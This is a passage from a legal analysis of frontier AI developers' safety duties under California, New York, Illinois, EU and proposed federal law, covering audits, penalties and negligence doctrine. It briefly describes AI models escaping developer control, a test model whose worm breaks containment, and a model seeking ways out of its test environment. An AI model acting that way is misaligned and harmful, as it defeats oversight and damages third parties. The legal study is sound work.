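# Legal safety duties of frontier AI developers and the legal force of audit findings

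## What are the duty, the audit and the finding?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Lawmakers in the European Union and several American states have begun to place safety duties on these companies, and some also want an outside auditor to check the work. This raises two legal questions. The first is how demanding the duty should be. The law could require a developer only to keep its own promises or to do whatever a reasonable developer would do, and it could expect more of a bigger company or a riskier model. The second is whether a developer must make the changes an auditor tells it to make, or may weigh the advice and decide for itself.

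Both questions depend on a vocabulary that is still settling, and people in the field use some of the words in conflicting ways.

### Developers, frameworks and catastrophic risk

Statutes use numerical thresholds to define frontier developers. California's SB 53 (archived in AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which in California are those with annual revenues above $500 million.

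Computing power is a proxy for what a model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, because capability bears more directly on risk than computing power or spending does. But with a computing-power threshold, a company can often work out before it starts training whether the law will apply to it, and an outsider may be able to check. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider both points when it recommends changes to the definitions. The statute's opening findings also acknowledge that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

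A safety framework is the developer's published document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. American laws call it a "frontier AI framework". The statute lists the topics, and the developer writes the content for each. The topics are the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous, how the developer tests for that level, which safeguards apply when a model reaches it, who decides on release, and how the developer protects the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts).

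SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few listed forms: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, now *Public Act 104-0538*, has the same definition, as does New York's law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps both thresholds but words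 the weapons item differently and adds cyber weapons to it. Its sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was introduced and referred to committee on 23 July 2026.

The definition of catastrophic risk needs a number because the ordinary meaning of "catastrophe" doesn't specify how much harm is enough. A company that must assess and report catastrophic risks has to know which scenarios to include, and a prosecutor has to be able to prove that one was missing. The choice of threshold is political. An earlier draft of SB 53, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, set it at 100 people.

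The thresholds specify the size of the harm but not its probability. No percentage defines "foreseeable and material", so it is unclear whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance of 60 deaths counts. The harm must also come from a "single incident". A thousand separate thefts of $2 million each would cost $2 billion in total, but none would come close to the threshold on its own.

### Four kinds of safety duty

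A legislature that wants developers to be safe can write the duty in at least four ways, and everyday life has examples of each.

Whether someone has met a duty to achieve a result depends only on the outcome. For example, if a dairy has a duty to sell milk free of listeria, it breaches that duty when a bottle it sells contains listeria, however clean its plant was.

Whether someone has met a duty to take reasonable measures depends on what they did. A shopkeeper has to take reasonable care that customers don't slip, which means mopping up spills, putting out a sign and checking the aisles now and then. If a customer falls anyway, the fall alone doesn't prove that the shopkeeper breached the duty. The customer has to show that a careful shopkeeper would have done more. Nobody has written down in advance how often the shopkeeper must check the aisles, and the answer probably differs between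 a flower shop and a bookshop.

Another kind of duty is to follow a set procedure. For example, a landlord who must have the gas boiler inspected every year breaks this duty by skipping an inspection, even if the boiler is in perfect order. If he has it inspected on time, he has kept the duty even if the boiler leaks a month later, though he may have broken a different one.

Last, the law can hold people to their own published promises. For example, if a swimming pool puts up a sign promising a lifeguard at all opening hours, and a rule makes such signs binding, the pool is in breach whenever it is open without a lifeguard. A pool that never put up a sign would not be in breach of that rule.

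Each design has a weakness when the harm is rare and enormous. A breach of a result duty may be discovered only when the disaster happens, and the company may not be able to pay for the damage. A duty to take reasonable measures can adapt as the technology changes, but a developer may not learn what counted as reasonable until a court rules. Required procedures are easy to check but can become outdated. Promises draw on the developer's expertise, which is valuable in such a fast-changing field, but they give it a reason to promise little.

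The American state laws mostly combine required procedures with commitments that developers write themselves. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on the listed topics. Once the developer has done so, the commitments in the framework are legally binding, according to an overview of these laws by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. SB 53's opening findings also say that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks. This passage explains why the Legislature acted and does not create an enforceable duty, though ordinary negligence law may impose one.

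### Penalties and damages

A developer that breaks its duty may face a regulator's penalty, a damages claim, or both.

A public authority brings the penalty case and does not have to show that anyone was harmed. The money goes to the state. The California clause quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The FRONTIER Act has the same maximum but counts each day of a continuing violation separately, so a developer could owe $30 million for a report that is thirty days late.

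A damages claim belongs to the person who suffered the harm. In a negligence case, the claimant must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the injury, and how large the loss was. The court bases the award on the size of the loss, so a cap on penalties does not limit it.

Suppose a developer skips a safety test that it promised in its framework. If no harm results, the state can still seek a penalty, but nobody has a claim for damages. If the untested flaw leads to a billion dollars of property damage, one maximum California penalty is a thousandth of the harm, and most of the developer's financial exposure comes from damages claims. The regulator can use an auditor's report as evidence that the developer broke a particular rule. The report may also be evidence of what the developer knew beforehand, which an injured person could use in a damages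 claim.

### Three kinds of outside check

People use "audit" to mean at least three different jobs, which a hypothetical example helps to separate. In its framework, a developer promises that before it releases any new model, it will spend twenty working days testing whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon.

In a model evaluation, evaluators give a model tasks, score its answers, and perhaps compare them with those of human experts. The result is a statement about the model's behaviour under test conditions.

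In a compliance audit, the auditor compares the developer's conduct with its framework or with the statute. The auditor might check whether the twenty days of testing took place, who signed off, and on what evidence. This may require logs and interviews but no access to the model. Illinois will require this kind of audit every year from 2028. METR describes it as procedural, meaning that the auditor reports on whether the developer followed the required processes and does not judge whether its models are safe.

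An adequacy assessment is an outside judgement of whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, for example whether twenty days are sufficient and whether these tests would catch a model that could really help. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the same distinction in its commentary on the FRONTIER Act, which provides for both kinds of review. Under the Act, an auditor certifies that a large developer follows its framework. For very large developers, an independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed private body, also assesses whether the framework is adequate.

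Whether a developer complied with its safety framework doesn't determine whether its model is safe. A developer can pass the compliance audit by fully following a useless framework, while another can violate an excellent framework even though its model happens to be harmless.

Auditors can judge compliance against the framework, but they need another standard to judge adequacy. The FRONTIER Act provides one, which it calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable when it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. The principle is clear enough, but applying it requires someone to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened and weigh it against future benefits.

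The terms are easy to confuse because sources define them differently. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" for any effort, however informal, to determine the properties of an AI system or its developer. Their term "frontier AI auditing" includes both checking a company's claims and evaluating its practices against outside standards. In the federal bill, "assessment" means only the licensed adequacy review. From here on, "compliance audit" and "adequacy assessment" have the narrow meanings given above, and "auditor" means whoever does either.

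### Findings, recommendations and orders

A finding is an auditor's conclusion about the facts, about compliance, or about adequacy. For example, the auditor of the invented developer might find that the tests ran for four days instead of twenty. A recommendation concerns what should happen next, such as holding the release until the other sixteen days are complete. Some laws use the term "corrective action" instead of "recommendation".

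A developer can accept an audit's finding but disagree with the proposed remedy. For example, it may accept that it tested the model for four days but prefer to release it to a few hundred vetted users while it does more testing. So a law could make findings hard to dispute and leave the choice of remedy to the developer.

An order differs from a finding or a recommendation because it comes from someone with legal power to command, and disobeying it is itself a breach. The FRONTIER Act separates the three. The IVO's report lists failures and weaknesses, and separately recommends corrective actions, but the IVO cannot issue orders. If it decides that a model falls short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who may order the developer to suspend or restrict the model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section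 Summary* (2026) puts the penalty for violating such an order at up to $10 million per violation per day.

### How much force can a recommendation have?

The terms "binding" and "advisory" are too coarse to describe the legal force of an audit finding. Several positions lie between a recommendation that the developer may ignore and one that forces it to stop, and some of them appear in real laws. The table arranges the positions from weakest to strongest, with the sixteen missing days as the example.

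| Legal force | What the developer must do | What that means for the release |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | Nothing | It can go ahead, and nobody outside need hear of the advice |
| Publication | Disclose the report or a summary | It can go ahead, but customers, journalists and regulators can read the advice |
| Written answer | Reply by a deadline and describe its response | It can go ahead once the developer has replied |
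| Comply or explain | Carry out the recommendation or give written reasons for not doing so | It can go ahead if the developer explains, say, that another test covered the same ground |
| Refusal only on listed grounds | Carry out the recommendation unless a reason on the statute's list applies | It can go ahead if delay would itself endanger people and the list includes that; "too expensive" fails unless the list includes it |
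| Adoption by default | Carry out the recommendation after a deadline, unless a regulator or court sets it aside | It must wait unless the developer wins a challenge |
| Veto | Obtain the auditor's consent first | It must wait until the auditor agrees |

Some steps change the developer's position more than others. Up to and including comply or explain, the developer keeps the decision, and a refusal can only embarrass it or create evidence that someone may later use against it. With listed grounds, a refusal can itself be unlawful, so somebody has to judge whether the developer's reason was permitted. The developer can still refuse on its own authority if it believes it has a permitted reason, and somebody else has to challenge the refusal. Under adoption by default, the developer has to bring the challenge to the regulator or the court, and once the deadline passes the recommendation binds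 it unless it wins. Under a veto, the release cannot go ahead if the auditor stays silent.

A law can combine several of these. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer has fourteen days to describe in writing what it has done or will do about the recommended corrective actions. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that response is adequate, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the original report. The scale measures only legal force. If a developer's insurers and largest customers read a respected auditor's published warning, it might change the developer's behaviour more than a legal duty to give reasons would if nobody read them.

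### Why the two questions belong together

The more precise the duty, the less an auditor has to decide. If the law requires publication within 30 days, the auditor counts the days. It then matters little whether the auditor's recommendation to publish is binding, because the statute already requires publication.

Somebody has to decide what a duty to take reasonable measures, or to reach an acceptable level of risk, requires for a particular model at a particular time. The developer can do so, but it has a commercial interest in the answer. A regulator can write rules, though probably not as fast as developers release models. A court will give an authoritative answer, but often after the harm has occurred. The auditor has seen the non-public evidence and can give its view before release, so it is the obvious candidate even if nobody planned to give it that role.

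Brundage and colleagues describe a mild version of this. They argue that standards of care for deploying frontier AI are unsettled, so a company that adopts such a system risks later being judged negligent, and a credible audit lets it document reasonable care in advance. They are discussing businesses that adopt the systems, but the same logic seems to apply to developers. An audit can also count against a developer, because it leaves a record if the developer ignored a clear recommendation.

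The FRONTIER Act goes further by requiring an organisation that applies for an IVO licence to propose the benchmarks and methods it will use to judge adequacy. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, an office the bill would create, decides whether to accept them. The government can also refuse or revoke a licence and set minimum requirements by regulation.

A legislature can avoid this by asking auditors only about compliance, as Illinois did, but then no outsider has to judge whether the framework is adequate. If it does ask auditors about adequacy, the legal force it gives their conclusions determines who defines the duty. When the auditor has a veto, a private firm decides in practice what the law requires of a given model. If the auditor's recommendations have no legal force, the developer decides until a regulator or a court disagrees.

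## What do current laws require frontier developers to do?

Three American states require large frontier developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks. The European Union requires them to assess and reduce the risks of their models, and gives them less freedom to decide what that involves.

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 is in force as of October 2026. It took effect on 1 January 2026, about three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), but its framework duty does not start until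 2028.

| Law | Main safety duty | Who owes it | Start | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same | The same | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State Attorney General |
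| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | The same | 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State Attorney General |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

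### "Write, implement, comply with"

The state laws are similar by design. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature then repealed the law it had just passed and replaced it with text close to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same regulatory template in California, New York and Illinois.

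The duties to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework are separate. A developer that writes a framework but never gives anyone the staff or authority to carry it out has probably failed to implement it. A developer that has a working process but overrides it to meet a launch date has failed to comply. Publication lets outsiders see what the developer promised.

Developers have the most discretion over what their frameworks say. SB 53, in the text that AGORA archives, requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten listed topics, including the risk from models it uses only internally, but sets no minimum standard for any of them.

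Penalizing developers for breaking their own safety frameworks gives their lawyers a good reason to advise vague wording. For example, one developer might promise in its framework to test every new model for twenty days and to hold back any model that gives real help with a biological weapon, while another promises to consider test results together with other relevant factors. If both test for four days, see a worrying result and release anyway, the first has broken its framework and faces a penalty. The second made a less cautious promise but has probably kept to its framework, because it did consider the result.

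The statute sets a low minimum standard. It defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a page of general aspirations arguably doesn't qualify. New York goes slightly further, as the Assembly print of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten topics. That would make it harder to defend a promise to consider relevant factors. New York has also given rulemaking power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, according to Pozza and colleagues. That office might ask for more, though how much more depends on the extent of its powers.

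The law sets the content of other duties. In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Illinois also requires a yearly compliance audit.

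These duties are more definite than the framework duty, but most of them concern information. In New York and Illinois, the rule closest to a ban on release bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, so a developer can comply without showing anything about its model's safety.

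Some duties, including incident reporting, apply to every frontier developer, but in all three laws the civil penalties for breaking them apply only to large developers. For example, California's SB 53 requires a start-up that trains a model above the computing threshold and earns $100 million a year to report incidents, but sets no civil penalty if it doesn't. SB 53 also has no rule for counting violations. If a developer skips the same promised test for three models, the Attorney General could plausibly claim three violations, and the developer could argue that there was only one because it made a single bad decision.

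Members of the public can't sue under the framework provisions. New York and Illinois expressly deny a private right of action, and in California only the Attorney General can recover the penalty, although an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue. All three laws preserve ordinary negligence claims, and an injured person might use the developer's framework as evidence of what the developer knew it ought to do.

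### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a developer can control the content of its own duty. In this published policy, the company sets out which safeguards it will have in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead, and the world may end up less safe.

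SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks by then, but it is doubtful that the law covered the pledge. The statute makes safety promises binding only if they are in the framework that the developer publishes to comply with it. Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for that purpose in December 2025 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A pledge that appeared only in the voluntary policy would never have fallen under the compliance clause.

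Even if the pledge had been in the statutory framework, SB 53 would have allowed Anthropic to remove it. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission, and the statute sets no test for the justification. Saying that competitors are catching up would probably be enough. The 30 days run from the date of the change, so the developer could drop the pledge, continue training and tell the public three weeks later. In the meantime, the old pledge might still be on its website. An Attorney General could perhaps argue that this was a misleading statement, but the developer would answer that the statute allowed it 30 days to publish the change.

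SB 53 would have prohibited some similar conduct. If Anthropic had kept the pledge in its framework, found its safeguards inadequate and continued anyway, it would have violated its own framework and faced a penalty. Rewriting the framework afterwards wouldn't have cured the breach. Changing the framework without publishing both the change and the reasons for it would have broken the publication rule.

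In this case, SB 53 would have required Anthropic to disclose that it had retreated from its pledge, but would not have prevented the retreat. Disclosure has some value, since journalists covered the rewrite within days and legislators now have evidence that competition can weaken voluntary pledges. But Anthropic did not need SB 53 to make it publish the change. To hold a developer to a pledge that has become burdensome, the state would need a further rule, for example that a weaker framework applies only to models whose training starts after the change.

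### The European test of acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act bases its duties on risk, so a provider can break them even while fully following its own policy. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents without undue delay, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

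The EU's AI Act has a wider scope than the American state laws. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the threshold at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American figure, and there is no revenue test. Besides mass death and billion-dollar losses, systemic risk includes significant effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they can spread at scale. A model that discriminated against millions of people might pose a systemic risk, though it would fall outside California's definition of "catastrophic risk".

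Article 55 doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. Providers can find guidance in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Article 55 lets a provider rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. Meta announced that it would not sign the Code, but Article 55 still applies to it.

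Like the American approach, the Code's chapter on safety and security requires a framework, but its fourth commitment adds a test. The signatory must set criteria for accepting systemic risk, including measurable tiers of capability, and apply them with a safety margin. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. SB 53 has no equivalent test. It requires a developer to describe how it reviews its mitigations before release, but does not specify what must happen if the review finds them inadequate.

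The signatory still writes the criteria, so it keeps a good deal of control here too, but it faces two outside constraints. First, under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a signatory will often have to use methods at least as good as the best available, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If other leading developers have learned to detect a danger, a signatory can't easily defend a framework that ignores their method. Second, the Commission can ask whether the criteria themselves satisfy Article 55. A California court hearing a penalty case, by contrast, would mostly ask whether the developer had covered the listed topics and kept its commitments.

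A signatory might rewrite its framework so that it stops for an unacceptable risk only when it is ahead of its competitors. In California, it would have to publish its reasons but could carry on. In Europe, it would have to explain how a rival's progress makes its own model's risk acceptable, and Article 55 contains no exception for providers that are behind. It might argue that its release adds little danger if similar models are already on sale, but the Commission could reject that argument.

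The Commission's powers are also much stronger. It can request information, obtain access to a model and order a recall. This enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under Article 101 of the Act, a provider with worldwide turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. Only the Commission can impose these fines, but companies that build products on a model can complain to it.

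It is unclear how much the European test adds in practice. "Acceptable" has no numerical definition, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only about two months. If the Commission always deferred to companies' own criteria, the European system would be close to California's, but with larger fines. The FRONTIER Act would put its own risk standard into American statute.

### The stronger wording that failed

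California and New York both came close to a duty that the developer couldn't write for itself.

SB 1047, a bill Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before releasing one, the developer would have had to take "reasonable care" to implement appropriate safeguards against the model causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would also have prohibited release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. The penalty for a first violation that caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a $100 million training run.

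An earlier version of the bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. Critics objected that nobody could honestly give that assurance, so the amended bill required reasonable care instead. Wiener and his supporters argued that this standard was already familiar from negligence law, which expects reasonable care of companies whose products might injure people. On this view, the bill mainly wrote down an existing duty and let the Attorney General enforce it without waiting for victims to sue. After the amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

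OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Researchers who release their models openly worried about being held responsible for what others did with modified copies. The field also has few settled practices, so a developer can't look up what reasonable care requires the way a builder can look up a building code. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* mentions the criticism that the bill's mandates were heavy-handed.

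When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, he objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models could turn out to be just as dangerous, so the law might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test. This suggests that selecting models by size was not the decisive problem. The two bills differed most in what they required of developers, and I suspect that difference mattered more than his veto message suggests.

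After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which reported in June 2025. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also required the developer to keep a safety and security protocol, which Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares with the framework that replaced it. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

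A developer that promised only to consider its test results could find that its model can help with a biological weapon and release it anyway without breaking its framework. The case for the prohibition in the original RAISE Act is that the Attorney General could have argued that such a release was unlawful whatever the framework said.

The argument against it is that the bill didn't say what probability of 100 deaths is unreasonable, or whether a model's benefits could justify a higher one. A cautious company might have withheld a useful model from New York, while a bolder one might have paid for a long memo explaining why its risk was reasonable. The Attorney General would also have struggled to prove how large a risk was before any harm had occurred, using evidence held mostly by the developer.

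Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger guardrails. Hochul justified the changes by saying that consistency with California would create "a unified benchmark" while the federal government lagged behind. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers introduced the replacement text the day before the 2026 session opened. The new text removed the prohibition and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

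Consistency spares companies from writing a different document for each state. It explains the choice of the weaker standard only because California had already enacted that one. By the time Illinois legislated, OpenAI and Anthropic approved of the bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

### Can the FTC enforce a voluntary promise?

The state laws may not last. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the New York and California laws could be prime targets under President Trump's executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. If the state laws stopped applying, developers' safety promises would still have some legal force through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The FTC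 might also be able to enforce promises that no state statute covers, such as Anthropic's voluntary policy or the White House Accord that the Associated Press reported in September 2026.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. For decades, it has used this power against companies that didn't follow their own published privacy policies. Many of those companies had no legal duty to make the promises in their policies, but customers were entitled to rely on those promises once they were made.

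A safety policy could work in the same way. Suppose a developer tells hospitals that outside experts test every model before release, then releases one without those tests. A hospital might well have chosen another supplier if it had known. The FTC would have a fairly ordinary deception case and wouldn't need to show that the model was dangerous.

A promise to pause is harder to enforce under the FTC's power over deceptive practices. The FTC would need to show that the promise mattered to customers, and someone who pays for help with spreadsheets may never have read the policy. Most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are not customers. The FTC could try its separate power over unfair practices, which covers substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, but then it would have to prove likely harm and weigh it against the benefits. The promise would also have to be specific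 enough to contradict, such as "We will not train a more capable model until these safeguards are in place" rather than "we aim to develop responsibly."

A promise about the future also isn't deceptive merely because the company later abandons it, if the company meant it at the time and announces the change. Privacy law limits this. In its 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the FTC objected when the company changed its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information it had collected under the old ones. Those customers had already handed over their information in reliance on the old policy. It is harder to identify what a chatbot's users handed over in reliance on a pledge to pause, though a business that signed a three-year contract because of the pledge would have a better argument.

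Even a successful FTC case might cost the developer little. The FTC generally can't obtain civil penalties for a first deceptive statement under Section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court removed its main way of recovering customers' money directly in court. The usual result is an order not to mislead people again, with penalties for violating it. Unless the order requires particular safeguards, the developer can comply by withdrawing the promise. Private individuals can't enforce Section 5, so enforcement depends on whether the commissioners in office want to bring a case.

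## How would a court decide whether a developer took reasonable care?

The state laws leave ordinary negligence law in place, so a person injured by an AI model doesn't have to wait for a regulator to act. Negligence law lets people sue anyone who carelessly injures them or damages their property. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), frontier developers already owe this general duty of care. But American courts have decided few cases, if any, about general-purpose models, so lawyers have to reason from cases about other things.

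Van der Merwe and his co-authors imagine a company that tests a model by asking it to write a computer worm. The worm gets through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. Suppose one of the victims is a hospital, and it sues. It has to prove four things:

- **Duty:** the developer had to take care not to harm people like the hospital. For injury and property damage, everyone owes this duty to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. The duty is narrower for purely financial losses.
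- **Breach:** the developer was careless, for example because it ran the test on a network with a known hole.
- **Causation:** proper containment would have stopped the worm, and the damage was a foreseeable kind of result.
- **Damage:** the hospital suffered a real loss, such as the cost of repairing its computers.

The judge decides whether the developer owed a duty, and a jury usually decides whether the developer breached it. The parties in a frontier AI case would probably argue mostly about breach and causation.

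### Weighing a precaution against a risk

The best-known test for breach comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, a barge called the *Anna C* was moored at a crowded pier in New York Harbor, loaded with flour. Two men from a tug badly adjusted its mooring lines to get at another barge. The *Anna C* broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs with pumps were close enough to save the barge, but it sank because nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, who was supposed to look after it, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier without a good excuse.

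The tug's side was at fault for the lines. The court also had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless to leave her unattended, because that would reduce its compensation. Judge Learned Hand wrote that this depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner would be at fault if

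B < P × L

Hand thought it fair to require someone on board during daylight working hours, because it was wartime and tugs were constantly moving barges in and out. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand counted the bargee's loss of freedom as part of the burden, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and did not decide whether a bargee also had to be on board at night.

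Suppose better isolation for a test network costs $500,000 and would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 billion in damage. The expected loss is $1 million, so a developer that didn't buy the isolation would be careless under the formula. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected loss is only $100,000, and the developer could reasonably decline to buy it. The answer therefore depends on the probability, which nobody has measured for frontier AI. British safety law gives more weight to safety, requiring a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

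Courts seldom do this arithmetic. Hand put no figures into his own formula, and he had written earlier, in *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940), that such factors are practically impossible to quantify. Judges usually just tell jurors to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. The formula still helps lawyers see that they need evidence of how likely the harm looked beforehand, how bad it could have been, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent.

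### Can a whole industry be careless?

Courts give weight to the defense that a developer did what all its competitors do, but they don't treat it as conclusive. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928, two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The government had broadcast weather forecasts by radio the day before, but neither tug had a radio that worked properly.

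In the trial judgment in *The T.J. Hooper*, Coxe (1931) found that four other tugs had set out with similar tows and taken shelter before the storm. Three of their captains testified, and he concluded that radio forecasts had persuaded them to take shelter. The captains of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* admitted that they would probably have done the same if they had heard the forecasts. No statute required tugs like these to carry radios, but Coxe thought that radios were almost universal on coastal tugs and that the owner had a duty to supply them.

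The owner appealed. Hand (1932), in *The T. J. Hooper*, reached the same result but disagreed that the industry had a general custom of supplying radios. Only one company supplied them, and elsewhere the crews brought their own or did without. Hand wrote that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that the courts must in the end decide what care requires (quoted in Whitney, *The T.J. Hooper*). A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it offered a lot of protection.

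Hand didn't need to condemn a whole industry, although people often cite the case as proof that a court can. Some tugs had radios, so he could hold that their owners or crews were right and the others were too slack. The Washington Supreme Court did condemn a whole profession's practice in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). It found eye doctors negligent for not testing a young patient for glaucoma, although their profession didn't routinely test people under 40 and only about one in 25,000 people in that age group had the disease. The test was simple and harmless, and the patient had lost much of her sight. Courts have rarely followed that decision.

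Industry custom creates a greater legal risk for a developer that does less than its competitors. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence.

### Expertise, published standards and statutes

Courts take a defendant's special knowledge into account. If a developer's researchers know that a model tends to look for ways out of its test environment, the developer has to act as a careful company with that knowledge would. It can't defend itself by showing that an ordinary software company would have missed the danger.

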